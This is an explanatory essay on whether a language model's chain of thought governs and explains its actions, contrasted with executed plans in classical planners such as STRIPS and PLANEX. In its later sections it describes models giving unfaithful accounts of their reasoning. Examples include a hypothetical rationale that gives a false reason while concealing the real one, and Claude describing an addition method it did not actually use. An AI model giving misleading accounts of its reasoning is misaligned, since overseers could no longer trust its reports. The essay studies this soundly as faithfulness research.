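# Executed plans and post-hoc rationales: whether a language model's stated reasoning determines what it does

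## Plans, rationales and three questions to ask of them

Planning, in artificial intelligence, is the problem of choosing a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. The classical tool is the symbolic planner, a program that takes a formal description of the situation, the goal and the available actions, and searches for a list of actions that reaches the goal. A second program then carries out the list. More recently, people have given such tasks to language models, which write out their steps, and their reasons for those steps, in ordinary English. This text can look much like a planner's list, but whether it governs the model's behavior as the list governs a robot's depends on how each text is connected to the actions that follow.

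A small errand makes the comparison concrete. A robot stands in an office and has to fetch a parcel from a storeroom. The storeroom is locked, and the key is in the hall. The errand is over once the robot holds the parcel. A symbolic planner might return this:

```
1. move(office, hall)
2. pick_up(key, hall)
3. unlock(storeroom, key)
4. move(hall, storeroom)
5. pick_up(parcel, storeroom)
```

A language model with the same facts might write this:

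> The parcel is in the storeroom, which is locked, so I need the key first. The key is in the hall. I'll go to the hall, pick up the key, unlock the storeroom, go in and pick up the parcel.

Both texts give the same actions in the same order. If the robot gets the parcel, a reader cannot tell from the texts alone which one controlled it. A program may have stepped through the list, with the paragraph serving as a caption for visitors. Or the language model may have issued the commands one at a time, while a script turned its paragraph into a list for the log. Brackets and underscores in a text don't show that it controlled the robot. The reader would have to find out which component reads the text and what that component does with it.

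An *executed plan* is a structured list of actions that a separate program, the *executor*, carries out, so the list determines what happens. A *rationale* is text in ordinary language offered as the reasons for an answer or an action.

Commercial software already contains lists that look like executed plans, although no program carries out their steps. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for writing and editing code with a language model. Codex has a tool called `update_plan`, which takes a list of steps from the model. Codex offered the tool by default until 31 August 2026, when a change made it opt-in (*The update_plan Tool Goes Opt-In*, 2026). A package on Docs.rs, a documentation site for the programming language Rust, contains a tool of the same name, in which each step has a status and at most one step can be in progress. A programmer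 wrote in a code comment that the function "doesn't do anything useful" beyond letting the model record a plan for other software to display. The list does stay in the conversation, where the model processes it again later, so it may well have some influence, but that influence has to be measured and can't be inferred from the list's layout.

### How a language model writes and acts

A language model is a neural network, a large stack of simple numerical operations. Training on enormous amounts of text, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of its internal connections. The network processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed, numbered vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. For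 example, a model with the errand in its prompt will put most of the probability on "hall" after the words "The key is in the".

Every token the model writes becomes input for the tokens that follow, so written text can change what comes later. But the computation that produces each token doesn't appear in the text, and it may determine things the text never mentions. Since both are always possible, we can't tell from the architecture alone whether a model's stated reasoning determines what it does.

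A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write such text by including a few worked examples in the prompt, and large models then did better at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Developers have since built *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, using more computation per question.

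The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) prints two responses, adapted from real ones, to a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. The system without reasoning first answers "sugar cube", then gives a somewhat strained explanation of how each line fits. The reasoning system first works through the lines, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. Each system generates its tokens in order, so the sugar-cube explanation cannot have caused the answer before it. The coffee-bean reasoning comes before its answer and could have caused it, but the order alone does not show that it did.

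Researchers disagree about how to describe that opportunity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to thinking out loud, where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning, and adds that a chain of thought elicited from a system that does not use one plays no role in that system. *Position* (2025), a paper against anthropomorphizing these tokens, prefers the neutral name "intermediate tokens" and calls it wishful to treat them as traces of thinking. The neutral name has an advantage, since "thought" presupposes an answer to an open question. But "chain of thought" is the established term, and it does no harm as long as it means only text in a certain position.

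To have the model move a robot, developers put it inside a loop and call the result an *agent*. The loop for the errand is almost the same as the one Bolin describes for Codex. An ordinary program sends the model a prompt that contains the errand and a list of tools, here `move`, `pick_up` and `unlock`. The model writes some reasoning and then a structured request, a *tool call*, to move to the hall. The program runs the call, which moves the robot, then appends the result ("the robot is in the hall") to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

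Only the tool calls act on the world. *ReAct* (2022), an early design that mixes reasoning with action, defines the agent's possible actions as the set Â = A ∪ L, where A holds the actions on the environment and L is the space of language. A "thought" is an element of L, and it neither changes the environment nor returns an observation. When the model writes "I'll unlock the storeroom", the door stays locked, and the sentence can matter only by making the later `unlock` call more likely. Line 3 of the planner's list works differently because the executor is designed to perform whatever that line contains.

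In Codex, the reasoning and the tool call are separate items. The reasoning item contains a readable summary and encrypted content that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. The user therefore sees a summary that is not quite the text that fed into the tool call.

### Looking behind the text

The numbers that a network computes while it processes text are its *activations*. In the usual architecture, the transformer, every token position carries a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying these internals, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as

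h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where hₗ stands for the activations after layer *l*. The attention part, Attn, mostly carries information between positions, for instance from "hall" to "key". The part called MLP transforms what is present at each position. The numbers come without labels, so even someone with complete access to them does not thereby know what the model has worked out.

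One way to find out is to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input while the model stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the name. For the errand, a researcher would run the model on many prompts, half with the key in the hall and half with it in the kitchen, record the activations before the first word of reasoning, and train a classifier to tell the two halves apart. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain the key's location, but the model may not use it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this and other weaknesses of the method. A probe's success is best treated as a reason to run a causal test.

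The causal test is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one part of the system to see what else changes. A researcher can add a quantity to the activations along the direction the probe found, pushing them from "hall" towards "kitchen". If the robot now heads for the kitchen, that is evidence that the information steers behavior, although the push may also have disturbed other things. Intervening on the text is easier. Anyone who can restart the model on an edited chain of thought can change "The key is in the hall" to "The key is in the kitchen" and let the model continue. As Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains, the restarted model cannot distinguish the edited words from its own.

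What such an edit measures is whether the text is a *mediator*, something through which a cause has its effect. The prompt may change the action by way of the reasoning text, or by way of activations that bypass the text, or by both. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) applied this kind of analysis to language models, to trace how gender bias flows from input to output. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the usual measure, the indirect effect:

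IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, z is the mediator, z₁ is its natural value, z₂ is the value the researcher forces on it (marked by "do"), and m is any number the researcher chooses to measure. Suppose m is the probability that the first tool call sends the robot to the hall, and z is the sentence about the key. If changing "hall" to "kitchen" in that sentence lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.15, the indirect effect is 0.80, and the sentence strongly influenced the call. If the probability falls only to 0.93, the effect is 0.02, and the model presumably took the location straight from the prompt. Either result applies only to that sentence and that edit, and another sentence in the same paragraph could have a very different effect.

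### Control, explanation, correctness

We can ask three questions about either text on the wall: whether it determines what the robot does (control), whether it reports what settled the choice (explanation), and whether the plan would work (correctness). People who ask whether a model "really follows its reasoning" often have more than one of these in mind.

A plan can control an agent's actions to varying degrees, and planning researchers debated how much it does long before language models. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) contrasted two views of how plans are used. In the first, plan-as-program, the plan directly determines what its user does. The executor adds no judgment, and if it gets into trouble it returns control to the planner. In the second, plan-as-communication, which they preferred, the plan is "one resource among others in continually redeciding what to do".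 An agent that has its earlier plan in the prompt but still generates each tool call afresh fits the second view much better. For example, if the plan includes getting a key to the storeroom and the agent finds the door open, it may skip that step.

Agre and Chapman counted the freedom to reinterpret a plan as a strength. Someone on the way to the kitchen for a pen should take the pen lying on a desk outside the door. They have a point, and a plan's weak control over action is not in itself a defect. But it changes what a supervisor approves by signing off on a text in advance. Approving a list that a mechanical executor will run means approving the actions, but if the agent may reinterpret a paragraph at every step, the supervisor has approved only the text.

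A plan can completely control what a system does without explaining why. The planner's five lines list the actions but give no reasons for them. To learn why the planner chose this route, a reader would have to look at its search procedure and the facts it started from. A rationale is meant to give the reasons, but they may not be the real ones. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes chains of thought that take part in the computation from those that rationalize an answer already reached. It also cautions that text which does take part may still leave out relevant computation, so a large indirect effect would not show that the rationale is a complete explanation.

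A plan is correct if its steps would achieve the goal in the world, however the text was produced. In the parcel example, the steps are correct if, starting from the office with the door locked and the key in the hall, they would put the parcel in the robot's grip. Somebody could check that without knowing whether a planner, a language model or a person wrote them. The check does require looking at the actual hall, since a plan that is right on paper can fail if two keys are lying there. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates sound reasoning from faithful reporting for a related reason: a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately.

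The answer to any one of these questions can easily differ from the answers to the other two. For example, if a cleaner moves the key to the kitchen after the planner has got its facts, the executor still follows the planner's list to the hall and finds nothing to pick up. The list fully controlled the robot, but it contained no reasons and it did not work.

Now suppose the key is in the hall and a language model drives the robot. The robot goes to the kitchen because the model's prompt includes records of six earlier errands, and the key was in the kitchen every time. Afterwards the model writes, "I went to the kitchen because the key had always been there." If the robot's destination changes when a researcher edits the six records, that sentence is a good explanation. But the model wrote it too late to control what the robot did, and it is useless as advice for fetching this parcel because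 the key is in the hall.

Finally, the paragraph on the wall may be a sound recipe that would get the parcel for anyone who followed it, even though a human operator is steering the robot by remote control and letting it into the storeroom with a master key. In that case the paragraph didn't move the robot and doesn't give the operator's reasons for the route, but a visitor who watches the parcel arrive will probably still credit the paragraph.

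## How a symbolic system executes the plan it shows

Researchers in classical planning have defined what plans like the five-line one for the parcel errand mean precisely enough that we can work out, before the robot moves, what deleting a line will do. These definitions also help us find cases where the robot's behavior doesn't match the list on the screen.

### The errand as a planning task

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition. A planning task is

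Π = ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩

where S is the set of possible states, A is the set of actions, s₀ is the initial state and G is the set of states in which the goal holds. The transition function γ takes a state and an action and returns the state that results. For some pairs it has no value, which is how the definition represents an impossible action. An action a is *applicable* in a state s if γ(s, a) has a value.

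A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩, and each action leads from one state to the next, sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The plan is *executable* if every action aₜ is applicable in state sₜ₋₁. It is *valid* if it is executable and the last state, sₙ, belongs to G.

Nobody writes γ out state by state. A planner computes it from short descriptions of the actions. In the errand, a state is a set of facts, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Each action has preconditions, which must be in the current state, and it deletes some facts and adds others:

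| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move(x, y)` | `robot_in(x)`, `next_to(x, y)`, `unlocked(y)` | `robot_in(x)` | `robot_in(y)` |
| `pick_up(o, x)` | `robot_in(x)`, `in(o, x)` | `in(o, x)` | `holding(o)` |
| `unlock(r, k)` | `holding(k)`, `fits(k, r)`, robot in a room next to `r` | nothing | `unlocked(r)` |

The office is next to the hall, the hall is next to the storeroom, the key fits the storeroom, and the office and hall are unlocked. These facts never change, so the trace below leaves them out.

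| State | Action just taken | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | none | `robot_in(office)`, `in(key, hall)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` |
| s₁ | `move(office, hall)` | `robot_in(hall)`, `in(key, hall)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` |
| s₂ | `pick_up(key, hall)` | `robot_in(hall)`, `holding(key)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` |
| s₃ | `unlock(storeroom, key)` | `robot_in(hall)`, `holding(key)`, `unlocked(storeroom)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` |
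| s₄ | `move(hall, storeroom)` | `robot_in(storeroom)`, `holding(key)`, `unlocked(storeroom)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` |
| s₅ | `pick_up(parcel, storeroom)` | `robot_in(storeroom)`, `holding(key)`, `unlocked(storeroom)`, `holding(parcel)` |

The goal is `holding(parcel)`, which is in s₅, so the plan is valid.

### Deleting a line

Suppose someone deletes only line 2, `pick_up(key, hall)`. The first move still leads to s₁. The next action is now `unlock(storeroom, key)`, which requires `holding(key)`, but s₁ contains `in(key, hall)` instead. So γ(s₁, `unlock(storeroom, key)`) is undefined, and the shortened list is not executable.

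A *plan validator* is a program that makes this check. Howey and Long built the best-known one, VAL, for a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which planning researchers usually write their actions and problems (*The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, 2003). VAL takes the action descriptions, the initial state, the goal and a plan, and determines whether the plan is valid. It would reject the shortened list before the robot left the office. Relying on this result still requires some trust in the program, because VAL's code contains many speed optimizations that make it hard to see whether it implements exactly what PDDL is supposed to mean (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018).

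Without a validator, the plan fails when the robot reaches the hall. An executor that checks preconditions at each step will detect there that `holding(key)` is missing and stop. One that doesn't check will turn the robot's empty gripper in the lock and then drive the robot at the locked door. The robot doesn't pick up the key in either case, although it is in the same room, because the plan has no line for that action. A language-model agent with the same four lines in its prompt might well take the key.

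The deletion is an intervention in the sense of the previous section. Because the executor is so simple, the result clearly shows that the list controls the robot, and anyone with the table of actions can predict where the edited list will fail.

### How STRIPS finds a plan

The scheme of preconditions, deletions and additions comes from STRIPS, a planner that Fikes and Nilsson (1971) built for a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. STRIPS stores facts as logical formulas and uses a theorem prover to test whether the goal follows from them. If the proof fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the present situation and the goal. It then looks for an action whose additions would let the proof continue and makes that action's preconditions the new subgoal. This strategy, *means-ends analysis*, came from an earlier program, GPS.

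On the errand, STRIPS first tries to prove `holding(parcel)` and fails. The action `pick_up(parcel, storeroom)` would add the missing fact, but it requires the robot to be in the storeroom. The robot can move there from the hall only if the storeroom is unlocked. Unlocking it requires the key, and taking the key requires the robot to be in the hall. The action `move(office, hall)` is applicable right away, so STRIPS applies it to its facts, returns to the subgoal that needed it, and continues until it can prove the original goal. The search therefore reaches the actions in roughly the reverse of the order in which the robot will perform them.

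Often several actions could reduce the difference, and STRIPS has to choose which branch of the search to pursue. Its scoring rule considers such things as how many goals remain. The finished plan doesn't show these choices, and they can matter a great deal. In one of Fikes and Nilsson's test problems, the robot has to turn on a light switch that it can reach only from the top of a box. STRIPS returned six steps:

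```
1. go to box 1
2. climb onto box 1
3. climb off box 1
4. push box 1 to the light switch
5. climb onto box 1
6. turn on the light
```

The plan is valid, but steps 2 and 3 are useless, and its six lines don't show why they are there. Someone watching the robot might suppose that it climbed up to look for the switch. Fikes and Nilsson attribute the extra steps to their scoring rule, which made the search largely "depth-first", meaning that it tended to follow one branch to the end before trying another. Presumably STRIPS satisfied the requirement that the robot be on a box before it considered the requirement that the box be next to the switch.

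### How PLANEX carries a plan out

STRIPS produces the plan, and a second program, PLANEX, carries it out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes the first version of PLANEX. Because a real robot bumps into things and misjudges distances, PLANEX works out before each step which part of the plan, if any, would still reach the goal from the present situation, rather than simply running the steps in order.

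For this it uses *kernels*. The kernel for step i is the set of facts that must hold now for steps i to n to succeed. Fikes computes the kernels backwards. The last one contains the facts that prove the goal. Each earlier kernel contains the preconditions of its own step, plus whatever the next kernel requires that this step doesn't add. For the errand, again without the facts that never change, they are:

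| Kernel | Facts that must hold | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | `holding(parcel)` | none, the errand is over |
| 5 | `robot_in(storeroom)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` | `pick_up(parcel, storeroom)` |
| 4 | `robot_in(hall)`, `unlocked(storeroom)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` | `move(hall, storeroom)` |
| 3 | `robot_in(hall)`, `holding(key)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` | `unlock(storeroom, key)` |
| 2 | `robot_in(hall)`, `in(key, hall)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` | `pick_up(key, hall)` |
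| 1 | `robot_in(office)`, `in(key, hall)`, `in(parcel, storeroom)` | `move(office, hall)` |

PLANEX checks the kernels from the highest-numbered down until it finds one that is true, performs that kernel's step, and then repeats the search. If nothing goes wrong, this runs the steps in order. If the robot drops the key after step 2, kernel 3 is false and kernel 2 is true again, so it picks the key up again. If the robot arrives in the hall and its sensors detect that the storeroom is already unlocked, kernel 4 is true, so it goes straight in without the key.

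The fact `in(parcel, storeroom)` appears in five of the six kernels, and testing it five times would be wasteful because each test requires a call to the theorem prover. PLANEX therefore stores the kernels together in what Fikes, Hart and Nilsson call a *triangle table* (*Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, 1972). Each step of the plan has a row and a column. A fact that a step requires is in that step's row, in the column of the earlier step that added it, or in column 0 if it was true from the start. For example, `holding(key)` is in the row for `unlock` and the column for `pick_up(key, hall)`.

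A triangle table therefore contains a kind of reason that the bare list lacks. The robot picks up the key because unlocking the door requires it. But these reasons show only how the steps depend on one another, so a triangle table for the light-switch plan would include reasons even for the useless climb. The robot climbs onto the box so that it can climb off, and it climbs off so that it will be on the floor when it has to push. These reasons are all accurate, but they don't show that the search took a poor branch.

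PLANEX would have left the climb out. Once the robot is on the floor next to the box, the kernel for pushing is already true, and PLANEX tests it before the kernels for climbing. Fikes and colleagues describe this as a pleasant side effect of checking from the end, which sometimes corrects STRIPS's blunders. An operator who had read the six-step plan would therefore have seen the robot perform only four of the steps.

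### When the displayed plan is not what runs

A symbolic system executes the plan it shows if its executor steps through the same list the operator is reading. By 1972, SRI's system had departed from this, because its executor, PLANEX, ran a generalized version of the plan STRIPS had produced, with parameters in place of many of the names.

In an example from Fikes and colleagues, a robot has to fetch a box from the next room. STRIPS plans for it to go through door D1 from room R1 to room R2, then push BOX1 back through D1 into R1. Before execution, the system replaces the names with parameters and restores only those it needs to prove the goal, here BOX1 and R1. The doors and the robot's starting room are left unspecified. Another of their plans takes the robot from one room through a second into a third. If the robot finds the door between the second and third rooms locked, PLANEX may be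 able to use the unspecified parameters to fill in other names and repeat the first part of the plan, so that the robot goes through a fourth room instead, on a route that was not in the printed plan.

A display can also be made separately from the start. VAL can print a report on a plan, with graphs of changing quantities and a chart of when each action happens, but it works from whatever copy of the plan it receives. If somebody later revises the plan and sends the new version only to the robot, the chart will be out of date but look just as authoritative. An operator who needs to rely on a display should have the executor generate it from the structure it is stepping through, and should keep a log of each action as it starts.

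Even when the display and the executor share the same data, each line of the plan leaves details of the movement unspecified. Fikes and Nilsson distinguish an *operator*, which STRIPS applies to its facts during planning, from the *action routine* that moves the robot. In PLANEX's examples, the routine for going to a box computes its own path across the room. Likewise, `move(office, hall)` commits the robot to ending up in the hall, but a lower-level controller determines whether it passes to the left or the right of a ladder, so a supervisor who approves the plan has not approved a specific path.

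Replanning can substantially change what the robot does. Fikes traces on paper how he expects the robot to push three boxes together. The robot's stored facts put box B1 in the wrong place (it is already next to B2), omit box B5, and list a closed door as open. STRIPS produces a six-step plan. On the way to B1, the robot bumps into B5, backs off, photographs it and adds it to its facts. PLANEX then repeats the first step. When the robot finds no box where B1 should be, it corrects its facts, and PLANEX skips pushing B1 to B2. At the closed door no kernel is true any more, so STRIPS makes a new five-step plan that goes through a third room. The robot finally performs the last step of the original plan. By then it has started nine actions, and one of the original six steps never happened.

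Replanning also complicates the deletion test. Suppose PLANEX receives the errand without `pick_up(key, hall)` and computes its kernels from the remaining four lines. The kernel for the first move now includes `holding(key)`, since no later step supplies it. All the kernels are false at the start, so PLANEX calls STRIPS for a plan that makes one of them true. Any such plan involves picking up the key. The new plan restores the missing line, and the robot delivers the parcel. An investigator who compared only the outcomes would conclude that the deleted line had no influence on the robot, although the robot got the key only because PLANEX detected the gap and called STRIPS again. The investigator would need the log of calls to STRIPS to see this.

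Finally, a plan can control the robot perfectly and still fail if the descriptions of the actions are wrong. The errand's table puts no limit on how many things the robot holds, and in s₅ it holds both the key and the parcel. If the real robot has only one gripper, the last step will fail even though the five-line plan is valid. VAL can't detect this, because it takes the faulty table as input. The light-switch plan has a more extreme version of the same problem. Fikes and Nilsson note that their robot couldn't climb boxes or turn on switches, so no executor at SRI could have carried out that plan.

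### Whether plans should work like programs

Agre and Chapman, whose distinction between plan-as-program and plan-as-communication appeared in the previous section, thought these problems went deeper than engineering problems that better logs and better models could solve. Some of their objections to plan-as-program concern the work it requires. Chapman had proved that building such plans is computationally hard, and that it quickly gets harder as the descriptions of actions become more realistic. An executor without judgment also needs every detail spelled out, and real activity has too many details for that.

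The objection most relevant to the errand is that the line `pick_up(key, hall)` is useful only if something connects the symbol `key` to one particular metal object. Agre and Chapman grant that this is easy if every object has a bar code. But telling apart pieces of luggage at an airport, or cars in a parking lot, takes work and often knowledge that the plan doesn't contain. Treating the plan as a program obscures the fact that the executor has to do this work.

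People who follow directions do this work all the time. Agre described the three-block walk from his flat to the subway in one sentence, and three people who didn't know the area followed it without difficulty. The sentence mentioned Essex Street, which had no sign at that corner, and left out a detour around a fence. Walkers also had to avoid mistaking a parking lot for the "first right". They could fill in what was missing by looking at the street.

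Agre and Chapman also built Pengi, a program that played a video game without plans. In the game, a penguin kicks ice cubes at bees, and sometimes it has to kick a cube twice, first to line it up and then to hit the bee. A planner would write this as four steps, and its executor would make the last kick because it had reached the fourth step. Pengi makes that kick because its visual routines detect that the cube is in line with a bee. Both programs can play identically, so watching the penguin would not reveal whether the program was following a plan.

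In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a study of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system, Suchman (1985) made the broader claim that a plan neither determines what people do nor adequately reconstructs it afterwards. She begins with two navigators. The European one charts a course and relates every move to it. The navigator from Truk, in Micronesia, starts with only a destination and responds to wind, waves and stars as he goes. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, including the European's, is fundamentally like the second navigator's. She compares plans to maps, which can leave things out because the traveler will also have the terrain to look at.

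Suchman's point about reconstruction also applies to robots. A report that the SRI robot "carried out its plan to push the boxes together" would leave out the collision, the repeated step and the detour through the third room. A writer could easily omit these without meaning to mislead. But her general argument about whether plans control action is about people, and it doesn't carry over to a machine whose executor only steps through a list. Agre and Chapman don't deny that such a machine can exist, but they think it is a poor way to organize activity.

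The planners had never claimed that a fixed list was enough for every situation. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) already called such plans "simple", since they were for one robot with one goal in a world that stayed still, and proposed ways to relax those limits. PLANEX could also repeat steps, skip them and trigger replanning. Agre and Chapman criticized this kind of repair, comparing it to waiting for a car to hit something before changing direction. In Fikes's scenario, the robot does discover box B5 by driving into it.

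The comparison slightly understates what PLANEX could do, since it also took advantage of luck when it skipped a push because the two boxes were already together. But it could do this only within limits. In the box-fetching example, any box would have satisfied the goal, but the system settled on BOX1 before execution began. A robot that chose its object in advance in the same way would go straight past the pen on the desk outside the kitchen in Agre and Chapman's example.

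In another reply, Matthew Ginsberg criticized "universal plans", which specify in advance what to do in every possible situation, and extended his criticism to Pengi. In Chapman's summary of the argument, universal plans are infeasible because their size grows exponentially. So if searching for a plan takes too much computation, preparing a reaction to everything that could happen may too. This suggests that an agent in a complicated world will need to work some things out ahead of time, though it doesn't restore the case for blind execution.

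Agre and Chapman acknowledged that many activities require plans, and that Pengi might sometimes have to refer to one if the game were harder. They expected such a plan to be in natural language or something very much like it, and to leave out whatever Pengi could handle unaided.

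## When a rationale is post hoc, unfaithful or merely incomplete

An investigator could learn why the SRI robot skipped a step by reading PLANEX's code and log. A language model's rationale comes from a network of unlabeled numbers, with no comparable program to read. Researchers have therefore tried to define what makes a rationale a true account of how the model reached its answer, and in doing so have distinguished several faults that are easy to confuse.

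### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its prediction, and *plausible* if it convinces people. The paragraph about the locked storeroom is highly plausible, because needing a key is a good reason to go and get one, but it would be equally plausible if the model had sent the robot to the hall out of habit.

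An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the sensible-looking explanations come with the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

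For a similar reason, they want human ratings kept out of any test of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model's process would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, for instance when a judge reads a convincing account of why a program predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

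### Three ways to connect prompt, text and answer

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls reasoning *post hoc* if the model generates it after the conclusion is established. A chain of thought written before the answer can still be post hoc, if the model's activations determine the answer before it writes any reasoning. For example, a model asked to think first and then name the room with the key could write three sentences about the hall, then copy "hall" from the prompt rather than from its reasoning.

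There are three basic arrangements:

```
chain:    prompt → text → answer
fork:     text ← prompt → answer
mixture:  prompt → text → answer, and also prompt → answer
```

In a chain, changing "hall" to "kitchen" in the reasoning text sends the robot to the kitchen, and changing the prompt while holding the text fixed makes no difference. In a fork, the reasoning is post hoc, so editing it makes no difference, but changing the prompt while holding the text fixed changes where the robot goes. In a mixture, either edit can matter, and if the prompt and the text disagree, the robot's destination depends on which has the stronger effect.

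Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tried to sort real models this way in *Correlation or Causation*. They replaced the written steps with random content while keeping the prompt. In a separate test, they added a wrong suggestion to the prompt ("I think the answer is…") while keeping the steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and task | Unedited | Random steps | Wrong suggestion | Arrangement, on their criteria |
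|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 99.8 | 99.4 | 82.6 | fork |
| GPT-4, multiplication | 81.6 | 4.0 | 84.8 | chain |
| DeepSeek-R1, addition | 99.6 | 27.8 | 97.8 | mixture |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, appears in two different rows, so the arrangement can vary within a single model. Presumably it could add without writing anything down but needed the written steps to multiply. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, relied heavily on its written steps even for addition.

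The labels are cruder than the numbers because they depend on whether a change is statistically significant. On one set of logic problems, a drop from 70.8% to 62.6% counts as an effect of the text, while on another a drop from 68.6% to 63.7% does not. The suggestion test is also narrow. Fu and colleagues use a fourth label, "isolation", for cases where neither edit has a significant effect, as when GPT-4 answered questions from a Chinese civil service exam. But the question itself is in the prompt, and a model that answers correctly after somebody has scrambled its reasoning must be getting the answer from the question, which in ordinary terms is also a fork. Fu and colleagues think a language model's behavior is most likely a mixture of reasoning and explaining.

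### Post hoc but true, causal but misleading

Suppose the model chooses the hall as soon as it has processed the prompt, and then writes, "The key is in the hall, so I'll go there first." Editing that sentence has no effect on what the robot does. But the model did choose the hall because the key is there, so the sentence is accurate. Lanham and colleagues point out more generally that reasoning can be both post hoc and faithful, or neither. They add that there is no strong reason to expect post-hoc reasoning to be faithful. This seems right, because if the answer doesn't depend on the text, the model can write something false and still answer correctly.

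Text that controls the answer can also mislead. Suppose one key is in the hall and a spare is in the kitchen, both equally far from the robot, and the prompt mentions that the manager prefers the robot to use the spare. The model writes, "The kitchen is closer, so I'll fetch the spare," and the robot goes to the kitchen. When a researcher changes "closer" to "farther", the robot goes to the hall instead. The sentence therefore controls the action, but the kitchen isn't closer, and the model doesn't mention that it wrote "closer" because of the manager's preference.

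This example is awkward for definitions based only on causal structure. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) has three requirements for a faithful chain of thought: the text must be enough to determine the answer, there must be no shortcut from prompt to answer, and the text must play a causal role in producing the answer. The sentence about the kitchen could meet all three and still give a false reason. The sentence about the hall is true but fails because it plays no causal role. The requirements describe control well, but they don't capture faithfulness in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, which is the sense that matters to someone reading the text for an explanation.

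Lanham and colleagues mention two further ways that stated reasoning can affect a model's answer without faithfully describing how the model reached it. The extra words may let the network do more computation, whatever they mean, or their phrasing may carry information that a human reader can't see.

The questions of control and explanation can therefore have any combination of answers:

| | It reports the deciding factors | It leaves out or misstates them |
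|---|---|---|
| **The text drives the answer** | A model writes out the partial products of a long multiplication and adds them up from the page. | The robot goes to the kitchen because of the sentence "The kitchen is closer", which the model wrote because of the manager's preference. |
| **The text doesn't drive the answer** | A robot goes to the kitchen because the key was there on six earlier errands, and the model gives that reason afterwards. | A model adds two numbers by one method and afterwards describes another. |

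Real cases don't always fit neatly into one cell, because a text can have some influence and can be partly accurate.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The bottom-right example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, who traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. They trained a substitute for parts of the network, built from 30 million components called *features*, many of which are active only for something recognizable, such as numbers ending in 9. For a given prompt, they mapped which features contributed to which others to produce the answer. The map is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested such maps by suppressing or swapping features in the original and checking how its output changed.

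For 36 + 59, the map showed two parallel routes. One route estimated the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. A sum near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was Claude's answer.

Then they asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". Children learn this method at school, but it matches the map only for the ones digit.

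The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer. It is less clear how badly the explanation misreports the computation. Barez and colleagues class the case as a failure of completeness and call this kind of text "lossy, not false" because it leaves out the lookup features, which seems too generous. A lossy account would be something like "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit." "Carried the 1" describes a step, but the map shows a rough estimate in its place. The part about 6 + 9 does match a lookup feature in the map. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, in a prompt where Claude was completing the year of a journal citation, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

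Still, Claude may have carried even though the map shows no carry. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

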